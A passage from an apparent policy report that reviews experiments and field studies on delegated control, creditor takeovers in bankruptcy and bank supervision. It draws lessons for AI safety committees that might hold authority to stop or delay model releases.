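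Blame is another explanation, and it can also work against stopping. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people choosing for others favor sure gains because they will get credit for them, and avoid sure losses because they will be blamed for them. Consider a fund manager whose borrower has defaulted on a loan of 100. Closing the firm recovers 60 for certain, while keeping it open gives an even chance of 100 or 10, which is worth 55 on average. Closing is better, but the manager must then report a certain loss of 40 to the fund's investors. A manager who wants to avoid reporting that loss will wait, which is a missed stop.

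People tend to take less risk for others in experiments that make them feel responsible or hold them to account. This is more consistent with the drug experiment than with the idea that outsiders are naturally careful. Bringing in an outsider is therefore an unreliable way to get a cautious recipient. The outsider must also be held accountable for harm by someone who minds harm more than delay.

### Keeping control at a price

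*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority into a card game. The 504 subjects were mostly students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent had to settle on one of 36 cards. One card was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the other 35, one paid the principal 40, another paid the agent 40, and 33 paid nothing.

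Each player can pay for a chance to see all the cards. A chance of *e* costs 25*e*² points, so a 50 percent chance costs about 6. The principal starts with the right to choose the card but can give that right to the agent before either of them pays for a chance to see the cards. The player without the right can only recommend a card.

The four treatments differ in what each player earns from the other's favorite card. In two treatments, the principal earns 35 from the agent's favorite, so she loses little by giving up control and gains because the agent then searches harder. A principal who cared only about money would always hand over control in these treatments, but principals did so in only 35.5 percent of rounds in one and 42.7 percent in the other. In the other two treatments, the principal earns only 20 from the agent's favorite and should always keep control if she cares only about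 money. Principals handed it over in about 15 percent of those rounds.

In the treatment that most favored delegation, principals who gave up control earned 26.6 points on average, against 18.4 for those who kept it. Agents also did better with control, earning 18.1 instead of 15.9, so the two together earned about 30 percent more. Because principals chose whether to delegate, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, and by those estimates, keeping control was the less profitable choice in 92 percent of the cases where principals kept it. Practice helped somewhat, but in a version with 50 rounds and an even greater reward for delegating, principals still kept control in more than 40 percent of the last 25 rounds.

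Principals seem to have disliked watching an agent overrule them. A principal who had seen the cards and watched the agent choose his own favorite was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who had seen nothing and earned the same. In two further treatments, principals delegated 67.1 percent of the time when the rules prevented overruling and 41.3 percent when the rules allowed it, although delegating paid better in the second treatment. Only 60 people took part in these two treatments, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the motive is regret, since a principal who knows the cards also knows what she would have chosen.

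This is a bias of values, a preference for control itself, and the party on either side of a trigger could have it. A developer that writes its own threshold may set it where no model will soon cross it. A recipient may keep control after the reason for taking it has gone, which is an argument for contracts that return control automatically when a second condition is met.

However, people who do not yet have control may not want it. *Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013) reports a different game with 130 subjects, in which agents did not favor receiving the decision and found it rather a burden. The two results are compatible if people mostly prefer to leave control where it is. A reluctant recipient might show forbearance, and the accountable people who passed on the drug decision seem similarly reluctant.

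### Who searches, and who tells the truth

In Fehr and colleagues' game, players with control generally searched harder than their expectations about the other player justified. Players without control chose not to search at all in 28 to 54 percent of their choices, depending on the treatment and role, even though a 5 percent chance of seeing the cards cost only 0.06 points. Others without control searched more than they should have, so the group's average was about right. Angst and Borowiecki found no sign that receiving a choice made people work harder, so the extra effort seen in players with control may not appear in someone who gains it partway through.

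When the principal kept control, the pair lost more from the choice of card than from reduced information. In the treatment that most favored delegation, the average search efforts imply that at least one player saw the cards about 65 percent of the time under the principal and 72 percent under the agent. The principal's favorite card was worth 60 to the pair, while the agent's was worth 75. A safety committee is in a weaker position than these principals. If a developer's staff stop looking for problems after losing release authority, a committee without a laboratory cannot search harder to compensate.

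The game also produced real authority almost exactly as the theory predicts. Controlling players who had seen the cards nearly always chose their own favorite. Those who had not seen the cards followed the other player's recommendation about 95 percent of the time. This was the right choice because an informed player's favorite paid the controlling player at least twice as much as the face-up card.

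Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, studied what happens when the better-informed party can mislead the other. A worker knows which of four situations has arisen, and a manager is responsible for choosing one of three projects. In three of the situations, they agree on which project is best. In the fourth, the manager's best project pays the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's best project pays the manager 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise pays each of them 80. The manager can decide after hearing from the worker, or let the worker choose from all three projects or from a shorter list.

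Managers often kept the decision. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and distorted it when they conflicted, so their messages were more useful than the simplest theoretical predictions implied. But they lied where it did the most damage. Suppose the conflict arises in one case in ten and the remaining cases are split equally among the other situations. A worker who lies only in the conflict, by claiming that his favorite project suits them both, recommends that project in 40 percent of cases. A quarter of those recommendations are false, and each false one leaves a manager who trusts it with 10 instead of 120.

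As conflict became more likely, managers who delegated the choice of project removed more projects from the worker's list. An overseer could similarly let a developer choose among several forms of limited release but not a full release. This would use the developer's knowledge while ruling out the choice a misleading developer would most want.

### Control that passes after a default

Liu and Riyanto (2019), in *Liquidation policy and credit history in financial contracting*, come closest to testing a trigger in the laboratory. They tested Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, in which the threat of liquidation stops borrowers from pretending they cannot pay. A bank lends 14 points to a firm whose project succeeds two-thirds of the time and then yields 30. The firm must default if its project fails, and can choose to default even if it succeeds. After any default, the bank liquidates the firm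 with a probability the two sides agreed beforehand, and receives 12 points if it does. A firm that is not liquidated earns a further 64 points in one version of the experiment and 24 in the other.

The theory predicts a liquidation probability of 30 percent in the first version and 70 percent in the second, where the firm has less to lose. If every firm that could pay did so, 10 percent of loans in the first version and about 23 percent in the second would end with the liquidation of an honest, unlucky firm. Each of these liquidations would cost 52 points in the first version and 12 in the second.

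Liu and Riyanto found that the threat deterred firms from defaulting when they could pay. Showing banks each firm's credit history also reduced such defaults, and led to gentler terms in the version of the experiment where the theory already predicted leniency. Better information about the incumbent thus partly replaced harshness, as in the models of covenants and approval.

Their experiment can distinguish a firm that cannot pay from one that will not, which is very hard to do with real loans. But the bank makes no decision after the default, because an agreed probability determines whether the project is stopped. The results show that the threat of needless stops can discipline borrowers, but not whether a lender who was free to choose would stop projects too often. A direct test would let the lender see how the project is going before deciding whether to stop it, and would give some of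 the value of continuing only to the borrower.

*The Management of Innovation* (2017) is relevant to what could happen next in such a test. Its 576 participants played research units and customers who bargained over an innovation. In theory, a customer may refuse to give up ownership to a research unit that cannot pay for it. Communication reduced this problem. Hart's penniless entrepreneur might therefore have a slightly better chance of persuading an investor than his lack of money implies, although owning an innovation is not the same as having a right to stop a project.

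### Students, small sums and no institution

Fehr and colleagues paid their subjects about $35 for an hour in the main treatments. That is enough to make people think, but how the results would change if a firm or a career were at stake is hard to predict. Fear of blame would probably be stronger in an official who can lose her job for approving a harmful product than in a student approving an imaginary drug. The taste for control could weaken, because keeping it in the experiment meant losing only 8 points, or strengthen, because real control also brings status.

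Partners changed every round in the card game, so nobody could build a reputation or punish a player who had misled them. A safety committee meets the same developer repeatedly, so it can learn which of the developer's assurances held up, but it can also become friendly with the people it oversees.

Most of these subjects also decided alone, whereas many of the parties that take control after a trigger are committees. In experiments with teams, the average team values control about as much as an individual does, but teams that struggle to agree value it much more than teams that agree easily. A divided committee may therefore be the least willing to hand a decision back.

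Laboratory experiments also leave out the mandates, staff and deadlines that an institution might use to correct its members' habits. For example, a legal duty to count the benefits to users might offset some of the fear of blame, but these experiments cannot show how much.

No participants in these experiments judged evidence about the safety of an AI model, so the results give no estimate of how many dangerous models a panel would stop or how many sound ones it would stop by mistake. An experiment could test this by giving panels test results from sound models and from models with planted flaws, and varying whether the panel answers to the developer or to the public. The experimenters would know which models were sound, so they could count the needless stops.

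## Field studies of creditors who took over firms

Nobody knows whether a firm that its creditors closed was sound, as an experimenter would after planting the flaws. Comparing closed firms with firms that stayed open is misleading, because weak firms are more likely to close in the first place.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Some compare similar firms whose cases went to different judges. Others use the facts available at the start of a bankruptcy to estimate how much creditors would have received if the case had ended differently. One group invented a firm and set its value, so they knew in advance that breaking it up would be a mistake.

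Some studies count every sale of a bankrupt firm as a "liquidation", even when the buyer keeps the business running. A bankrupt firm may reorganize, which means its creditors exchange their old claims for new debt or shares and the business carries on. Someone may buy it whole, as a *going concern*, and keep running it, or a seller may break it up and sell the pieces. Only a break-up clearly stops the business. Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code is meant for reorganizing, though firms can also sell their assets under it. Under Chapter 7, a trustee must sell everything.

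### Similar firms before different judges

US bankruptcy courts assign cases to judges by rotation or lottery, and some judges move far more cases from Chapter 11 (reorganization) to Chapter 7 (liquidation) than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar firms with one building apiece. The strict judge liquidates 50 of them and the lenient one 30. Five years later, 64 of the buildings from the strict judge's cases are in use, compared with 68 from the lenient judge's. The judges treated 20 firms differently, so the 4 extra empty buildings imply that liquidation cut the chance of a building being in use by 20 percentage points. That figure applies only to borderline firms, since both judges would have treated the others alike.

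Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson (2019), in *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy*, used this method on 28,000 US firms that filed under Chapter 11 between 1992 and 2005. About 40 percent of them ended up in Chapter 7 liquidation. Five years after the filing, the sites of liquidated firms were 17.4 percent less likely to be in use than those of reorganized firms, even counting new occupants. Liquidation made no difference where many local businesses could have used the site, but it made the site over 30 percent less likely to be in use where few could. The gap also appeared where small businesses had trouble borrowing, but not where they could borrow easily.

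An empty building is not always a waste, since a similar shop may have opened nearby, so Bernstein and colleagues looked at areas where few buildings stood empty. They found a gap of about the same size. They also tested whether Chapter 11 was keeping hopeless firms on good sites. If it were, forcing those firms out should have brought in busier tenants, at least where many other tenants were available, but it did not. They still regard the evidence on efficiency as less than conclusive, and they measured only the use of real estate, not what creditors recovered or what workers lost.

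A creditor or a court official typically asks for the move to Chapter 7 liquidation, but the judge decides. This study is therefore better evidence of what is lost when a firm is liquidated than of how often creditors choose liquidation needlessly.

The judges may also differ in skill, the problem Chan and colleagues raised in their study of radiologists. *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience* (2022) compares new and experienced US judges and finds that the new judges' cases took 19 percent longer, incurred 31 percent more in fees and recovered 21 percent less for creditors. *The Value of Time-Tested Bankruptcy Judges*, a Smith School of Business brief covering 1,310 filings and 309 judges, adds that firms with experienced judges were far more likely to emerge intact. If the judges who liquidate most are also the least able, some of the empty buildings may result from poor handling. Bernstein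 and colleagues partly address this by showing that a judge's liquidation rate in the first half of his or her tenure closely predicts the rate in the second half, so inexperience alone does not explain strictness.

Judges may not be assigned to cases entirely at random. Research summarized by the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022) found a link between hedge fund investments and which judge was assigned, even among cases filed in the same office and year. Some investors may therefore be able to predict who will hear a case.

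### What creditors lost by liquidating

*Do the right firms survive bankruptcy?* (Antill, 2022) used the random assignment of bankruptcy judges in the United States to estimate a model of what creditors would have recovered from each possible outcome. By these estimates, firms were often liquidated when reorganization would have paid creditors more in total, and these mistakes cost creditors billions of dollars a year. In a 2019 summary of an earlier version, based on large firms, Antill wrote that very few firms reorganized when liquidation would have paid creditors more.

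The liquidations that Antill criticizes lost cash, unlike the investor's needless stops in Aghion and Bolton's model, which at least bring in more cash. A party that cared only about money and had a claim to all of it would have avoided the liquidations.

The harmful liquidations clustered in "363 sales", named after a section of the bankruptcy code, in which managers sell assets or the entire firm without a creditor vote, so creditors as a group were not clearly to blame. Antill suggests that some managers may be serving the senior lenders, who are repaid first, or hoping for a job with the buyer. According to another summary from the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2021), a quick sale deprives shareholders and junior creditors of the chance to wait and see whether the firm's value rises, while senior lenders would rather cash out before it can fall.

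Antill also estimated that creditors would have recovered far more on average if a court statistician had recommended an outcome in every case, using only data available when the case began. The people making these decisions therefore had enough information to do better, so the lower recoveries were more likely due to their motives or their skill at using what they knew.

LoPucki and Doherty argued in 2007 that sales bring creditors significantly less than reorganizations do. *Bankruptcy Noir*, a critique of their work, replies that a buyer pays an explicit price, whereas creditors in a reorganization receive new claims on the firm, and someone has to estimate what those are worth. If the estimates are too high, sales look worse than they are. The same doubt applies to Antill's results and to all other comparisons of sales with reorganizations.

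In *Dissecting Bankruptcy Frictions*, Dou, Taylor and colleagues (2019) estimated a different model of US bankruptcy and concluded that most of the waste comes from delay. They also found that conflicts of interest among creditors matter more than unequal information. In their model, giving everyone the same information would raise total payouts by 4 percent, and removing the conflicts would raise them by a further 18 percent. The two models differ on how much of the loss comes from needless liquidation, but in both, much of the waste comes from conflicts among creditors.

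### Lenders with ample collateral

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, debt holders stop even promising projects when stopping would repay them in full, but choose correctly when they are owed much more than stopping would recover. If the same holds in bankruptcy, a senior lender should favor a quick sale when the sale would repay it in full, and be more patient when its claim exceeds the value of the firm's assets.

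In *Creditor Control and Conflict in Chapter 11*, Ayotte and Morrison (2009) looked for this pattern in 153 large US businesses that entered bankruptcy in the second half of 2001. They had figures on secured debt (debt backed by collateral) for 89 firms.

| Secured debt compared with the firm's assets | Firms | Share that reorganized | Share in which junior creditors' committee objected to a sale |
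|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 44% | 11% |
| Less than half | 35 | 34% | 29% |
| Half or more, but covered by the assets | 25 | 21% | 48% |
| More than the assets | 20 | 47% | 20% |

Most of the firms that did not reorganize were sold. Reorganization was rarest, and junior creditors objected most often, where the assets covered the secured lenders' claims with little to spare. After adjusting for size and other differences, Ayotte and Morrison found that firms with no secured debt, or with more secured debt than assets, were 35 to 46 percentage points more likely to reorganize than the rest.

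Something else could explain the pattern, because these debts were not assigned at random. Firms whose assets are easy to sell can borrow more against them, and may also be better suited to a sale. But then reorganization should become steadily rarer as secured debt rises, whereas it becomes common again once the debt exceeds the value of the assets. However, the numbers are small, and the theory's more detailed predictions did not hold up. Ayotte and Morrison also say they cannot tell how much value the conflict destroyed, since some sales may have come too soon and others too late. A sale of the whole firm may leave most of its employees at work.

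Lenders can use loan terms to control a firm that its managers still formally run. A bankrupt firm usually needs cash, and half of the firms in the sample took out a new loan after filing. Of the loans with known terms, 72 percent set a budget for individual items, and overspending on one item by as little as 5 to 15 percent could count as a default. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers had formal authority over spending, while the lender had much of the real authority.

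### Swedish banks and former owners

When a Swedish firm went bankrupt around 1990, a lawyer took control as trustee and had to sell its assets for as much as possible. Strömberg (2000), in *Conflicts of Interest and Market Illiquidity in Bankruptcy Auctions*, studied 205 such bankruptcies from 1988 to 1991, all of owner-managed firms with more than 20 employees. In 70 cases, the former owner bought the business back and kept it going, even though the law looked likely to cause many needless closures. These buyers usually had a loan from the bank that had lent to the old firm. The other 133 cases that Strömberg classified included sales of the whole business to new owners and sales in pieces.

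Without random assignment, Strömberg estimated a model of the bank's choice. If nobody in the industry could buy the assets, selling them to an outsider would lose an expected 23 to 39 percent of their value. Sales back to the owner were more common when such a loss was likely, such as when the firm's competitors were also in trouble or its assets were specialized. The banks thus avoided many of the most wasteful liquidations.

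Banks lent former owners the money to buy back their firms partly for selfish reasons. Suppose a bank is owed 60, and a search for a new buyer will bring in either 80 or 40 with equal chances. The average price is 60, but the bank expects only 50, because it collects either 60 or 40 and anything above its claim goes to other creditors. If the business is worth 55 in the former owner's hands, the bank does better by lending him the money to buy it and taking its share of the future profits. The creditors as a whole would do better with a new buyer.

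In Strömberg's data, this bias toward the former owner was strongest when the expected proceeds just covered the bank's claim. Ayotte and Morrison found the American preference for sales under much the same conditions. Lenders in both countries were avoiding the risk of waiting. In the United States, the quick way to end a case was to sell the firm, while in Sweden it was often to return the firm to its owner. A creditor's caution can therefore cause either kind of error, depending on which option the law makes quick and safe.

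Low prices may have been less of a problem in Sweden than Strömberg's estimate suggests. Eckbo and Thorburn found no evidence that Swedish bankruptcy auctions led to fire-sale prices. They also found that banks often financed bidders, which may have helped keep prices up. Both results can be right if selling to an outsider would be very costly and banks usually prevented such sales.

### One hotel in 88 countries

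Djankov, Hart and colleagues (2008), in *Debt Enforcement around the World*, avoided the measurement problem by asking 344 lawyers and 34 judges in 88 countries what would happen to a hypothetical hotel. The hotel has 201 employees and is worth 100 as a going concern but only 70 if sold in pieces. It has lost money in a downturn and is about to default on a bank loan of 100. It also owes 36 to suppliers, workers and the tax authority.

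Respondents expected the hotel to survive as a going concern in only 36 percent of the countries, with 73 percent in rich countries and 16 percent in the poorest group surveyed. On average, the process would destroy 48 percent of the hotel's value. Breaking up the hotel would destroy 30 percent of its value in the 64 percent of countries where it happened, which contributed about 19 points to the average loss. Fees contributed another 14 points. Most of the remaining 15 or so came from delay, because a dollar recovered years later is worth less. The case was designed so that closing the hotel was always the wrong decision, but closure still accounted for less than half of the average loss.

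The bank's claim equals the full value of the hotel, so the bank would gain from keeping the hotel open. The hotel usually failed because the law kept the bank from doing so. In Italy, a court could approve a reorganization only if the bank was repaid in full and the other creditors received 40 percent of their claims. A hotel worth exactly what it owed the bank could not meet that condition, so it would automatically be sold in pieces. In the Czech Republic, the official in charge earned more for each sale, which was a reason to hold many small ones.

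Seizure by the bank worked extremely well in countries that allowed a *floating charge*, which is collateral covering the entire business, but poorly where a lender could take only specific assets as collateral. A bank with a claim only on a hotel's building has little reason to care what the hotel would earn.

These are experts' predictions about a deliberately easy case. The bank knows the hotel is viable, the hotel needs no new cash, and its manager has no special knowledge that a replacement would lack. The study therefore tests whether creditors have the power and motive to save a good business, but assumes they are competent to do so.

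### British banks with the power to close firms

Britain in the 1990s is the natural place to look for creditors who close too many firms. According to Franks and Sussman, British courts strictly enforced a lender's rights, whereas American judges reviewed a secured lender's decision to liquidate. In *Financial Distress and Bank Restructuring of Small to Medium Size UK Companies* (2005), they found that the main bank usually held most of a distressed firm's collateral and most of the rights to liquidate it.

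Franks and Sussman's data came from three unnamed banks and included 542 firms that were in the banks' special units for troubled borrowers in 1997 and early 1998. The banks attempted rescues instead of simply closing troubled firms. Franks and Sussman report that because one lender had most of the power, these rescues were largely free of creditor runs, in which each creditor grabs what it can before the others do. A firm might get time and attention from its main bank but could expect few concessions and little debt forgiveness.

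Franks and Sussman also tested whether the bank's collateral influenced its decisions in the way Ayotte and Morrison later proposed. Ayotte and Morrison report that the British results fit the theory but were not statistically significant. The results are therefore weak evidence of a bias toward liquidation, even though British banks had ample opportunity to act on one. But no comparable group of British firms was outside bank control, so the data cannot show that the banks saved the right firms.

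Gennaioli and Rossi (2012), in *Contractual Resolutions of Financial Distress*, try to explain why creditors with this much power often reorganize viable firms. Suppose closing a firm would bring in 100 and continuing would bring in 110, but the owner can divert a fifth of future earnings. A bank entitled to everything would get 100 from closing and only 88 from continuing, so it would close the firm. If the contract gives the bank only 80 of the 100 and the rest to small creditors with no say, the bank would keep the firm open, because it would still get 88 from continuing. It would still close a firm that would bring in only 90 by continuing, because it would then get only 72.

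In this model, giving the bank less collateral removes its bias. This depends on courts that limit how much an owner can divert. If the owner could divert four-fifths of future earnings, the bank's share of the closing value would have to fall to 20 to keep it impartial, and the bank might never have lent the money. Gennaioli and Rossi argue that British loans secured by a floating charge had roughly the right structure.

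### Firms that should have closed

Other studies suggest that too many firms survived bankruptcy. *Financial Contracting: A Survey of Empirical Research* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) describes a 1995 study by Edith Hotchkiss in which 40 percent of firms that emerged from Chapter 11 had operating losses over the next three years. It also describes a comparison of judges by Chang and Schoar, which found that firms whose judges favored debtors were more likely to return to bankruptcy or shut down. *Bankruptcy as Filtering Failure* examines large US bankruptcies from 1981 to 2010 and finds that firms did not catch up with their industries afterward.

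Continuing losses do not prove that a firm should have closed, because its creditors might have recovered even less by selling its equipment. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that bankruptcy mostly destroys healthy businesses.

A change in who held control may partly explain the difference. Ayotte and Morrison cite research in which shareholders received something in 80 percent of Chapter 11 cases from the early and middle 1980s, even though they are last in line to be paid. In their own sample from 2001, shareholders received something in only 18 percent of confirmed plans. Over roughly the same years, sales of whole firms rose from under 20 percent of large Chapter 11 cases to about 75 percent. If managers and shareholders controlled the earlier cases, we would expect missed stops in those cases, and needless stops would have become the greater danger as senior lenders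 took over. This is only a plausible reading because the studies use such different measures.

Roberts and Sufi conclude that creditor control in bankruptcy seems to increase firms' value overall, but say more evidence is needed. They also survey creditors' influence before any missed payment, and report that firms cut investment sharply after breaking a covenant.

### Which creditors stop too much

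Ample collateral is the best-supported warning sign. A lender has little to gain from waiting if a quick sale would repay it in full. Such a lender is most dangerous when its claim is also large enough to give it influence over the case.

Thin markets for a firm's assets make each liquidation more wasteful, because the assets sit idle or go to someone who can do less with them. They do not make creditors more eager to liquidate, and in Sweden they made banks less eager. The waste may be growing. Payne, Mann and Sloan note that intangible assets such as software and brands are generally considered very hard to put to another use, and firms increasingly depend on them.

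A creditor's power alone is a poor predictor of whether it will stop too much. The British banks had great power, and the hotel did best where its bank could take over the whole business. Creditors owed more than the firm is worth also show little sign of stopping too much, since they would get most of the gain from a recovery.

An AI safety committee that is blamed for accidents but never for delays is like the well-secured lender. Giving its members a stake in the benefits of good releases would make it like the lender whose claim exceeds the firm's value. But the stake should be in benefits to users, because a share of the developer's profits would also make the members care about revenue from unsafe models.

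### Hiring someone who can run the firm

Few lenders know how to run a factory or a hotel chain, and neither did the Swedish trustees. Strömberg describes lawyers who handled several bankruptcies at once and were responsible for every major business decision while a firm stayed open. They also could not raise new senior loans to pay its bills, so they were reluctant to keep firms running for long. They typically sold a going concern within a month or two, usually without a rival bidder. Their lack of operating skill and cash led them to sell quickly, although they had no financial reason to hurry.

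Creditors who lack the knowledge to run a firm can choose who manages it. Roberts and Sufi describe a 1990 study by Stuart Gilson in which banks often became major shareholders of distressed firms or appointed new directors, and more than half of the old directors left. In Ayotte and Morrison's sample, 70 percent of chief executives lost their jobs in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, compared with 55 percent in a similar study of the early 1980s and about 45 percent at large US companies in ordinary times. Shareholders, rather than creditors, probably dismissed some of the chief executives in the sample in the hope of avoiding bankruptcy.

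The new managers may have helped. In Hotchkiss's 1995 study, firms that kept their old management did worse after bankruptcy. In 1997, Hotchkiss and Robert Mooradian studied "vulture" investors, specialists who buy the debts of troubled companies, at 288 US firms that had defaulted on publicly traded debt. Operating performance improved more when such an investor became chief executive or chairman, or gained control of the firm. That is the most direct evidence that a creditor can be a competent operator. But these investors choose their targets, and they may choose firms that were going to recover anyway. Their success is also weak evidence about ordinary banks, which cannot choose which of their borrowers default.

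A party that takes control may do better to keep the incumbent. Povel and Singh (2006) cite evidence that more than half of going-concern sales in Swedish samples returned the firm to its former owners. Bankruptcy in Sweden also automatically ended the chief executive's employment, so buyers had to decide whether to rehire the incumbent. *Control Benefits and CEO Discipline in Automatic Bankruptcy Auctions* finds that they took the chief executive's quality into account when deciding whom to rehire. New owners who cannot run a business themselves may still be able to judge who can, and Medallia's lenders relied on that ability when they retained its chief executive.

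In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Couwenberg and de Jong studied both successful and failed restructurings of small and medium-sized Dutch firms that were guided by their banks.

Creditors can therefore control a firm without knowing how to run it, by hiring people who do. This seems to work often enough that a creditor's ignorance of the business is a weak reason to deny it control. A safety body with a veto could likewise hire people who can interpret evaluations. If it had to run the developer, many of the suitable managers and researchers would already work there or for a rival. A safety body would also find it harder than a creditor to tell whether it had hired well. A creditor who picks a poor manager will see the firm's cash dwindle within months, but a safety body whose evaluator overlooks a danger may not find out until after the release.

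## Studies and case reports of public authorities in control

Creditors who decide badly usually lose some of their own money. Public officials who close a bank or reject a drug have no money at stake, but they can lose their reputation or job. If people blame officials mostly for the harm they allow, authorities with a duty to protect the public are likely to stop things they should allow. Drug regulators sometimes do this, but bank supervisors have more often waited too long to act.

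### One bank, two examiners

A state banking department and a federal agency both supervise each American bank with a state license. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. Examiners inspect the bank's loans, question its managers and rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme difficulty). A bad rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can stop it from merging or opening branches.

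Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting healthy state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months at small banks. Congress wanted to spare banks two inspections a year, but it also accidentally created a natural experiment, because the calendar determines which examiner comes next, regardless of the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

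Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, including 69 percent of the serious ones (to a rating of 3 or worse), but 45 percent of the upgrades. After a bank's first federal inspection, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks. At the next state inspection, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100. Federal and state examiners differed most in their ratings of management, which leave the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. Some began adjusting their books up to six months before the federal team arrived, so the ratings may understate how much the examiners differed.

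The evidence suggests that state examiners let problems continue, although a gap between state and federal ratings could also mean that federal examiners are too harsh. States with wider gaps had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the federal bailout money from the 2008 crisis. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to fall later to a rating of 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks lent less under federal examiners. They warn that the link with failures is a correlation and that the right number of troubled banks is not zero.

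Part of this leniency looks like a bias of values, and from the state's point of view it may not be a mistake. The gap was about 50 percent wider where local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. A state official who makes a local bank shrink will hear from people who lose jobs and loans, while a national insurance fund bears much of the cost if the bank later fails.

Lack of competence explains some of the rest. States that spent a larger share of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, had narrower gaps, while the number of examiners per bank made no difference. Ignorance probably led to leniency here because an examiner who overlooks a bad loan has no reason to lower the rating.

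Corruption seems to explain little of the leniency. Fewer examiners left for jobs in the financial industry in the lenient states, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired. State agencies charge fees to the banks they supervise, and they were especially lenient with big banks, which pay the most. But big banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the fees may not be the reason.

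Before the rotation, both supervisors oversaw these banks at the same time. Ratings became milder once the supervisors started taking turns, so sharing the work with a lenient supervisor weakened the strict one. Two evaluators of AI models could also alternate at the same developer. Alternating would show how much the choice of evaluator matters, but the developer might save its riskiest release for the lenient evaluator's turn.

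Individual examiners also differ. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, found that when examiners rate a bank, they give nearly half the weight to the quality of its management, and that they disagree about the weights even when they agree about the problems. Some of this disagreement is noise, and it does damage, because a bank that happens to draw a tough examiner cuts its lending for years. But examiners' discretionary ratings also predict a bank's decline better than a simple model based on hard data. Moderately limiting the weight on subjective matters made the ratings more accurate.

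### The cost of closing banks late

Leniency is most expensive when a bank is already insolvent, because its owners have little left to lose and may gamble on a recovery at the FDIC's expense. After the savings-and-loan crisis, in which almost a third of America's savings and loan associations failed, Congress passed a law in 1991 meant to make supervisors act sooner. It set triggers based on a bank's capital, which is what the bank would have left after paying its debts. When capital falls below 2 percent of assets, the supervisor refers the bank to the FDIC.

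Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, examined 433 commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. They recalculated each bank's capital after writing down its bad loans by standard amounts. According to Hellegaard (2017), in *Closing Failing Banks Sooner Could Save Billions of Dollars*, the banks' recalculated capital had fallen below 2 percent, on average, 12 to 18 months before they closed. Closing them earlier could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of what the closures cost the FDIC.

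That saving is an upper estimate, and it comes from banks that did fail. A rule strict enough to catch them earlier would also have closed some banks that were going to recover, and the losses from those closures would reduce the saving. But a different method gives a similar delay. Loveland (2016), in *How prompt was regulatory corrective action during the financial crisis?*, used the sale prices of failed banks to estimate what their loans had been worth, and found that regulators had shown forbearance for up to 18 months before seizing them.

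Part of the problem was that the incumbent supplied the signal. Banks report their own capital, so a bank that is slow to admit its losses can stay above the trigger while it is insolvent. Loveland found that failed banks had consistently understated the damage to their loans. Hart's example raised the same difficulty with unreliable signals.

However, supervisors sometimes acted late even when they had information. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, kept its "fundamentally sound" rating until six days before it collapsed in 2008, according to the Cato Institute, although examiners had spent more than 100,000 hours on it in the previous three years. Agarwal and colleagues describe a congressional investigation that blamed the delay largely on inconsistent oversight by the bank's two regulators.

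Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, estimated a model in which regulators weigh their dislike of closing a bank against the risk that waiting will cost the insurance fund more. They found that regulators delayed closures partly to defer costs. Regulators were also reluctant to close very large and very small banks, and political influence affected their decisions.

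An official who closes a bank today must answer for a definite loss, while one who waits may see the bank recover or leave the loss to a successor. The same attachment to the status quo that kept new drugs off the market in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment can therefore keep a failing bank open.

### What stricter examiners did after 2008

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the rotation of examiners to measure the benefits and costs of strict supervision. It compared banks that happened to be due for a federal inspection early in the financial crisis with banks due for a state one. The first inspection mattered for years because supervisors soon had too much to do and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

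| Outcome | Average | Effect of stricter supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank failed | 3.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Time until a failing bank closed | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| FDIC's loss on a failed bank, as a share of its assets | 22% | 9 points lower |
| Growth in lending, 2008 to 2013 | 14% | 6 points lower |

Supervisors decided most of these failures, so the first row shows that similar banks were more likely to stay open if their first examiner was lenient. Correia and colleagues see the lower losses as a benefit of strictness but leave open whether the extra closures were good for society. The banks that lenient examiners spared may have included both hopeless ones and ones worth keeping.

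The smaller loss per failure rests on only 116 failures, and it could arise partly because strict examiners closed healthier banks. It also does not mean that strictness saved the FDIC money overall. Suppose that out of 100 banks of equal size, lenient examiners close 2, at a cost of 29 percent of assets each, and strict examiners close 5, at 20 percent each. The total cost is 100 percent of one bank's assets under strict examiners and 58 percent under lenient ones. Strictness saves money only if the 3 extra banks would otherwise have failed later and cost more than 14 percent of their assets on average.

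The fall in lending is also hard to judge. Some of the lost loans might only have kept insolvent borrowers afloat. But lending to businesses fell too, and business loans had lower default rates in the crisis, so strict supervision probably deprived some sound firms of credit.

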